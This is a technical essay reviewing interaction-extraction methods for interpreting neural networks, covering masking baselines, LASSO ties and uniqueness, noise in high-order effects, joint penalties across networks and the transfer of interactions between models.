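In HotpotQA, human annotators marked the sentences needed to answer each question. Kang and colleagues scored each of the ten strongest interactions for an input by the fraction of its sentences that the annotators had marked. If the annotators marked sentences 3 and 7, the interaction {3,7} scores 1 and {3,9} scores ½. SPEX had a higher average score than third-order Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shapley at every number of training masks. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest third-order interaction SPEX found consisted of exactly the three annotated sentences.

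The average is less informative about interactions than this example. A single annotated sentence scores 1 by itself, so a method can get a high average without grouping the right sentences. A perfect average is also impossible, because these questions need at most three sentences. Three sentences form only seven non-empty sets, so at least three of the ten interactions must include a sentence that the annotators did not mark. The highest possible average is 0.925 for three annotated sentences and about 0.77 for two.

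A high score suggests that the model used the sentences people consider necessary and that the method detected this. A low score is harder to interpret because HotpotQA takes its text from Wikipedia, and a language model that remembers the relevant article may not need the annotated sentences. An accurate explanation would then differ from the annotations.

A researcher can test an extraction method by writing a function with known interactions, running the method on it as if it were a network, and comparing the extracted interactions with the known ones. For example, Butler and colleagues used a sum of ten random five-way parity terms, and the trees inside ProxySPEX performed poorly on it. They also built a function with terms for all the subsets of the ten sets of inputs, up to 311 terms. On that function, the trees did much better than a LASSO, random forests and small neural networks.

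If a method fails to find interactions planted in a function, the failure reveals a problem with the method, because the interactions are there. A pass shows only that the method can find interactions of the planted kind. Butler and colleagues used two functions, and a test with only the hierarchical one would have missed the weakness. Even a planted answer may not be unique when a method can use both AND and OR terms. Chen and colleagues constructed a five-variable function that has one correct description with four terms and another with six. A method that returns the longer list has reproduced the function without recovering the planted terms.

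Butler and colleagues scored these tests by R² instead of checking which sets each method returned. This is reasonable for parity terms because they are orthonormal, so a high R² implies that the coefficients are accurate overall. But a high R² does not imply that the AND effects are accurate after the surrogate is converted. If the output has a variance of 1 and one five-way parity coefficient is off by 0.05, R² falls by only 0.0025. The conversion multiplies the coefficient's error by 32, so the AND effect of those five variables is off by 1.6.

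### What the masked inputs represent

All of the tests that score predictions on masks depend on the masked inputs being suitable test cases. When half of a film review is replaced with copies of an unknown-word token, the text is probably unlike anything in the classifier's training data. For images, Zhang and colleagues overwrite features in an early layer of the network, which can produce a state that no actual image would produce. The surrogate may predict the network's outputs on such inputs very well and still be a poor guide to its behaviour on natural ones.

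Ren, Zhou and colleagues show that a poor choice of baseline can create interactions. For example, the function (p − 2)(q − 3) outputs 1 for the input p = 3, q = 4, but the explanation of that output depends on the baseline. With baseline values of 2 and 3, masking either variable makes the output zero. With baseline values of 1 and 1, the output is 2 when both variables are masked, −2 when only p is present and −1 when only q is present.

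| | Baseline 2 and 3 | Baseline 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 2 |
| Effect of p | 0 | −4 |
| Effect of q | 0 | −3 |
| Effect of the pair | 1 | 6 |
| Shapley values of p and q | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 and 0 |

Both lists reproduce their own four outputs exactly, so R² cannot be used to tell which baseline is better. For a product of more variables, m wrong baseline values can turn one effect into as many as 2ᵐ, because masking then removes only part of the product and the rest appears as extra effects on smaller sets of variables. Blurring an image can have the same result, because coarse shapes remain.

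One reply is that a baseline should be judged by its effect on the network, however odd it looks to a person. Ren, Zhou and colleagues argue that a strange-looking value does not necessarily create abnormal features inside a network. They measured how much of the original effects survived masking, together with any new effects that masking introduced, so lower numbers are better.

| Replacement for masked pixels | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
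|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred image | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values drawn to fit the visible pixels | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Drawing replacement values that fit the rest of the input keeps masked inputs closer to natural ones, but it can restore what the mask was supposed to remove. If "never" is masked in "Her acting never fails to impress", a language model might well put it back. Ren, Zhou and colleagues instead learn baseline values that remove as much of the existing effects as possible without introducing new ones. Learning these values takes a lot of computation, but they had the best scores on both datasets.

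This result follows partly from the method's goal. Ren, Zhou and colleagues define the best baseline as the one that gives the simplest explanation, so a short list of interactions obtained with it is weaker evidence that the network itself is simple. There may also be no correct baseline to learn. In (p − 2)(q − 3) + (p − 5)(r − 1), setting p to 2 removes the first product and setting it to 5 removes the second, but no single value of p removes both.

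A more direct check is to change the input in a natural way and see whether the network responds as the interactions suggest. Kang and colleagues did this with their simplified trolley problem, which ends by warning that pulling the lever may cause strain because "you haven't yet stretched". For a small Llama model, SPEX gave negative effects to many words in that sentence and to "you haven't yet" as a group. This was surprising because the warning should have made the correct answer easier to find. Deleting the sentence raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%. This supports the claim that the sentence misled the model, but does not test the three-word interaction separately.

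Butler and colleagues' experiment on attention heads avoids the baseline problem because switching off heads was the change they wanted to study. They used their surrogates to choose which heads to keep, then measured the model's accuracy on 111 exam questions not used in the fit. Models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate than those pruned with a LASSO or with the best of 5,000 random choices, so the choice of heads generalized to new questions.

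### Outputs and internal computation

A surrogate can pass all of these tests without describing how the network computes its output. Consider two small networks with inputs of 0 or 1:

- Network A computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂).
- Network B computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Both networks output 1 when at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Minimising the sum of absolute effects therefore gives the same explanation for both, a single OR effect of 1. But Network B's three hidden units correspond exactly to the three AND effects of 1, 1 and −1 in the longer description. For this network, the L1 penalty selects a description that matches the outputs but not the internal computation.

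Testing more masks can't distinguish the networks, because both give the same output for every mask. A researcher would have to change something inside them. For example, switching off the third hidden unit of Network B changes its output from 1 to 2 when both inputs are present. The OR surrogate can't predict this change, because none of its terms corresponds to that unit.

Closely matching a network's outputs with very few interactions is evidence that the outputs have a simple description, but many different computations can produce outputs with the same description, as the two networks show. Lou and colleagues claim that such a match demonstrates that the interactions are a language model's "primitive inference patterns", but this does not follow from the match. Zhang and colleagues also call AND and OR interactions primitive inference patterns, but later in the same paper they write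 that networks may use other kinds of pattern, that their method projects these onto AND and OR terms, and that the explanation is "not fully equivalent" to the network's true function.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a general limit of methods that study only inputs and outputs. It proposes stating which questions an explanation should answer and testing it on those. For the AND–OR procedure, the question is what the network outputs at each of the 2ⁿ masks, and an R² of 0.997 is a very good score. Questions about hidden units require other experiments, whose results can also be ambiguous. A large network often has several pathways that can each produce the same output, so switching off one may not change the output even if the network normally uses it.

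## Whether the extracted set is unique and stable

The AND–OR procedure picks the description with the smallest sum of absolute effects, but two descriptions with very different meanings can have the same sum.

### Ties between equally short lists

Take two variables that are 1 when present and 0 when masked. At every mask,

x₁ + x₂ = (x₁ and x₂) + (x₁ or x₂).

When one variable is present, only the OR term on the right is 1, and when both are present, both terms are 1 and sum to 2. Each description has two effects of size 1, so its L1 norm is 2. No description has a smaller norm, because the outputs on the full and blank inputs differ by 2.

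On the left, each variable adds 1 regardless of the other's value, so the function has no interaction in the statistical sense. The right side lists two interactions between the variables and no single-variable effects. A reader who saw only that list could easily conclude that the network responds to the pair as a unit.

Mixtures of the two descriptions also tie. For any c between 0 and 1, the function can be written with effects of 1 − c for each variable alone, c for the AND and c for the OR, which sum to 2.

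Ties like this are common among AND and OR terms. Any description without negative effects has a norm equal to the gap between the full and blank outputs, so two such descriptions of the same function always tie. For example,

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + (all three) = (any of the three) + (x₁ and x₂) + (x₁ and x₃) + (x₂ and x₃),

with four terms on each side. Ten variables give 2,036 distinct terms but only 1,023 masks besides the blank one, so at least 1,013 independent identities link the terms. Each identity produces a tie for some function, since moving its negative terms to the other side leaves two descriptions with only positive effects.

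*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) gives a condition that guarantees a LASSO fit has only one solution. Roughly, no term may equal a weighted sum of other terms with weights that add up to 1, even after the signs of some terms are changed. Columns of random continuous numbers satisfy this with probability one, but AND and OR terms violate it because x₁ = (x₁ and x₂) + (x₁ or x₂) − x₂, where the weights 1, 1 and −1 add up to 1. Using more masks does not help, since the identity holds for every mask.

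*On the Distribution, Model Selection Properties and Uniqueness of the Lasso Estimator* (2017) shows that the condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary, so a solution can still be unique when the condition is violated. Whether a tie occurs can also depend on the outputs. For example, the function "x₁ or x₂" has a single best description, one OR effect of 1, even with the same terms available.

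### Two extractions from one network

Chen and colleagues tested how much the starting point affects the extracted interactions. They fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an early language model, to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences. They extracted interactions twice from the same network and sentence, drawing the starting values of γ (which divides each output between the AND and OR parts) from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the overlap between the two runs' 100 strongest interactions of each kind.

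| Network | Overlap of AND sets | Overlap of OR sets |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| BERT-large | 17.8% | 20.9% |

Chen and colleagues summarise this as "only 21% overlap", the highest of the four figures. With ten variables, two random choices of 100 non-empty sets would share 9.8% on average, so the AND sets from BERT-base overlapped little more than they would by chance. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, because many inputs have fewer than 100 salient interactions, and the rest of each set would then be small effects ranked almost arbitrarily. But Chen and colleagues also show a sentence whose five strongest interactions differed between two runs.

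They suggest that the two runs reach different local minima with similar losses, but this cannot be the full explanation. The loss is a sum of absolute values of effects, and each effect is linear in the γ values, so the loss is convex and every local minimum is a global minimum. If the two runs ended at different losses, at least one stopped before reaching the minimum. If both reached it, they found different solutions with the same loss.

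When several descriptions have the same L1 penalty, gradient descent stays at whichever one it reaches. For x₁ + x₂, suppose γ starts at −0.3 for each single-variable mask and 0 elsewhere. The AND effects are then 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and so are the OR effects. The six effects sum to 2 and the penalty's gradient is zero, so the optimiser stays there. Starting with every γ at zero gives the additive description, except that each single-variable effect is listed twice, once as an AND effect and once as an OR effect. Fixing the starting point therefore makes the result reproducible but not unique.

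Incomplete optimisation is also plausible for the BERT runs. With ten variables, the random starting values produce absolute effects that sum to about 10,700 on average, and sets of four or more words account for more than nine-tenths of that sum. An optimiser that removed 99% of it would still leave about 107 from the random start. Checking the surrogate's fit would not reveal the problem, because every choice of γ reproduces the outputs exactly.

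A researcher can distinguish the two explanations without running the network again, by averaging the γ values from the two runs and computing the loss at the average. If both runs found a minimum, the loss at the average equals the loss of each run. If the average has a lower loss than either run, neither run had reached a minimum.

Solving the problem as a linear program would remove the doubt about convergence. The same solver can also find the smallest and largest values of each effect among the optimal solutions. For x₁ + x₂, the AND effect of the pair ranges from 0 to 1, so the outputs don't determine it. For "x₁ or x₂", the OR effect is 1 in every optimal solution.

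Restarts serve a different purpose when the penalty acts on a network's own weights. Allerbo and Jörnsten trained each of their networks from five starting points to avoid poor minima, which can exist because the loss is not convex in the weights.

### Noise in high-order effects

Even when the solution is unique, small changes in the network's outputs can also change the extracted set. An AND effect of order k combines 2ᵏ outputs, so if each output has an independent error with variance σ², the effect has an error with variance 2ᵏσ². Chen and colleagues prove this for both AND and OR effects.

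Suppose an input has ten variables and no real interactions, each output has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the cut-off for a salient effect is 0.2. Before any L1 fitting, the errors would produce the following AND effects.

| Order | Number of sets | Standard deviation of each effect | Expected number above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
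| 2 | 45 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 3 | 120 | 0.14 | 19 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.28 | 121 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.60 | 0.9 |

Over all orders, about 470 false effects exceed the cut-off, nearly half of all possible AND effects.

These errors rarely appear when a researcher repeats the queries to a frozen network, but they matter when comparing nearly identical cases. Chen and colleagues note that adding different small noises to an input can completely change its high-order interactions. A slightly different baseline could have the same effect.

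Zhang, Cheng and colleagues track interactions during fine-tuning and remove some of this noise with the small error term at each mask. Any remaining instability could still be mistaken for a change in the network. Extracting twice from the same checkpoint, with different starting values and slight noise, would show how much the extracted interactions vary when the network stays the same.

### When the LASSO finds the right terms

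Correlation between terms can make the LASSO select the wrong set even when there is no noise and the solution is unique. Under uniformly random masks, "x₁ and x₂" is active for a quarter of them and "x₁, x₂ and x₃" for an eighth. The second is active only when the first is, so their covariance is 1/8 − 1/4 × 1/8 = 3/32. Dividing by the standard deviations gives a correlation of √(3/7), or about 0.65. Different parity terms are uncorrelated over the same masks.

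Whether such correlations cause errors depends on all the true terms together. Suppose each false term is regressed on the true terms by least squares, and each coefficient is multiplied by +1 if the corresponding true effect is positive or −1 if it is negative. The LASSO can reliably recover the right set with the right signs only if, for every false term, these products add up to a number between −1 and 1. This is called the irrepresentable condition.

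Consider a network that computes

x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₁x₄.

Variable x₁ has no effect by itself, but it appears in all three pairs. Regressing x₁ on the three pair terms gives each a coefficient of 0.4. The coefficients sum to 1.2, so the condition fails.

The penalty itself introduces the false term. With half the average squared error as the measure of misfit and λ = 0.05, shrinkage leaves part of every pair effect unexplained. Every pair includes x₁, so a term for x₁ alone explains enough of the residual to enter the model. The LASSO on AND terms gives each pair an effect of 0.8 and x₁ an effect of 0.1. For smaller λ the false effect is 2λ, so it reaches zero only when the penalty is removed. If one of the three pairs lowered the output instead, the sum for x₁ would be only 0.4 and x₁ would satisfy the condition.

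Running the network on every mask does not solve this problem. *On the support recovery of marginal regression* (2019) shows that the condition remains necessary at the population level, where the LASSO uses exact correlations rather than sample estimates. No choice of λ removes the need for the condition if the method must work for every pattern of signs.

The failure is often limited. According to *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008), the LASSO can still keep the true terms and add only a modest number of false ones under a weaker condition. In the example, a cut-off of 0.2 would remove x₁ and leave the three pairs. The adaptive LASSO would also exclude x₁ if it started from a least-squares fit to all the masks, because that fit gives x₁ a coefficient of exactly zero.

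### A joint penalty across networks

Chen and colleagues proposed extracting interactions from several networks at once. They reasoned that an interaction found in different networks trained for the same task is more likely to be a faithful one. Write Iᵢ(S) for the effect of S in network i. Their penalty is

Σ over S of maxᵢ |Iᵢ(S)| + α × Σ over i and S of |Iᵢ(S)|,

with both sums covering AND and OR effects, and α between 0 and 1. If one network has an effect of 3 on some set, another network can have an effect of up to 3 on the same set without increasing the first part. An effect on a different set would add its full size.

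The second part is the ordinary L1 penalty. If it were left out, the method could add redundant effects to one network without increasing the penalty, as long as they stayed below the other network's effects on the same sets. Chen and colleagues also encourage agreement by giving the networks a common set of γ values and limiting how far each network may depart from it.

Chen and colleagues tested pairs of networks on sentiment classification, next-word prediction and recognition of the handwritten digit 3. The joint method found more shared interactions than the ordinary penalty on all three tasks, but its lists were slightly less sparse. For one sentence, BERT-base and BERT-large shared 25 of their 50 strongest interactions under the joint method, compared with 16 under the ordinary penalty. Raising α from 0 to 1 reduced the sharing but made little difference to sparsity.

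Joint penalties can also increase the amount of data needed. Negahban and Wainwright (2009), in *Simultaneous support recovery in high dimensions*, analysed the largest-effect penalty for two regressions with normally distributed predictors. If the two true sets of terms share a fraction q of their members, the joint method needs about (4 − 3q)/2 times as much data as two separate LASSO fits. That is half as much when the sets are identical, more when they share less than two-thirds of their terms, and twice as much when they share none. The result does not carry over directly to extraction from every mask, but it is a reason for caution about using a joint penalty on the BERT pair, whose separately extracted lists shared only about a third of their interactions.

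### Whether joint agreement is evidence

A joint penalty can create agreement between networks by breaking ties such as the one for x₁ + x₂. Suppose network A computes x₁ + x₂ and its partner computes "x₁ or x₂". If A is described as x₁ plus x₂, the two networks use three different terms, so the first part of the penalty is 3. If A is described as an AND plus an OR, the first part falls to 2 because both networks use the OR term. The second part is 3α either way. A different partner can make the same penalty select the additive description of A instead.

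| Partner's function | Description of A with the smallest joint penalty | Shared term |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ or x₂ | (x₁ and x₂) + (x₁ or x₂) | x₁ or x₂ |
| x₁ | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ |

Network A has the same outputs in both rows, so a shared term shows only that A's outputs can be described using that term. This is a weaker result than finding the term in A independently.

Comparing separately extracted lists avoids this problem. With the ordinary penalty, the lists share 16 interactions, while two random choices of 50 from about 2,000 would share about one, so the BERT networks do seem to have something in common. Random choice is an easy baseline to beat, though, since both lists may favour single words and pairs. The 9 additional interactions could reflect real similarity that ties had hidden, or they could result from a penalty that favours agreement.

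Pairing each network with an unrelated one would help test whether the extra agreement reflects common structure. If the joint penalty produced nearly as much sharing with a randomly initialised partner, the agreement would be weak evidence of such structure. Researchers could also report how much each network's L1 norm rises above the minimum it reaches when analysed separately. A large rise would mean that the joint method had made the network's description longer to match the other network's.

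Li and colleagues use joint extraction in their 2026 pruning study because of the sensitivity to γ. The penalty may inflate the share of interactions that survive pruning in that study, but it doesn't readily explain how that share changes as pruning increases. Accuracy dropped substantially only once pruning began to remove interactions of three or fewer variables as well as high-order ones.

### Transfer across inputs and networks

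In 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that language models from different developers share many interactions, especially those of one or two words. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with a distilled DeepSeek model based on Llama, and Phi-4 with another distilled DeepSeek model. They counted an interaction as shared if it was salient in both models and had the same sign. They extracted the interactions with Chen and colleagues' joint method, and chose a next word that both models ranked first. Both choices favour agreement, so the high overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how much remains when each model's interactions are extracted separately.

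Their test across inputs doesn't depend on a joint penalty between networks. They used 50 faces from CelebA, with a network that detects eyeglasses, and 100 motorbikes from ShapeNet, each divided into nine labelled parts. For each dataset, they built a dictionary of the 100 interactions that were most often salient. The dictionary covered, on average, 83.0% of an input's salient interactions on CelebA and 68.7% on ShapeNet.

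Zhang and colleagues don't report what coverage to expect by chance. Nine variables allow about 1,000 AND and OR effects, so a random dictionary of 100 would cover about 10%. A fairer baseline would also pick the most frequent interactions from the same inputs, as the actual dictionary does. If every input had 30 salient interactions chosen at random, such a dictionary would cover roughly a quarter of them for 50 faces and a fifth for 100 motorbikes. The reported coverage is well above both baselines.

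A preference for low orders could still explain much of this coverage. Nine parts form 9 single-variable sets and 36 pairs, each with an AND and an OR effect, so a dictionary of 100 can hold all 90 effects. If most salient interactions involved only one or two parts, coverage would be high even if each face had a different selection. Reporting coverage separately for each order would show whether larger combinations also recur. Zhang and colleagues also do not describe testing the dictionary on separate images, and their measure does not account for whether a recurring interaction has the same sign.

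Interactions transfer less well as their order, the number of variables they involve, increases. Zhang and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on different halves of an image dataset and measured how much of the first network's interaction strength also appeared in the second. The share exceeded 70% for single variables and was about 33% for sets of six. In *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that transfer from training to test inputs declined similarly with order in four networks.

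Both studies interpret the drop in agreement at higher orders as evidence that networks learn complex interactions that generalise poorly. Noise in the extraction would produce the same drop, because the error variance doubles with each added variable. To separate the two explanations, researchers could add small errors to one network's outputs, extract again, and measure how much agreement remains at each order. Only if agreement between different networks fell more steeply than this would it point to a difference in what they learned.

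The 2025 study also limits the claim that networks share common interactions. During overfitting, many high-order interactions with opposing effects appeared on only some of the inputs. These inputs were usually completely different for networks with different parameters in their early layers, even when the networks were about equally accurate. Two networks may therefore agree on most inputs but have very different interactions on those where either has overfitted.

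Zhang and colleagues concede in their 2026 paper that AND and OR interactions are "not the only possible representation" of a network's inference patterns. Transfer alone is not a reason to prefer them, because two networks that respond similarly to every mask will also have similar parity coefficients. Running the dictionary test with parity terms, or with AND terms alone, would show whether AND and OR terms together transfer any better.
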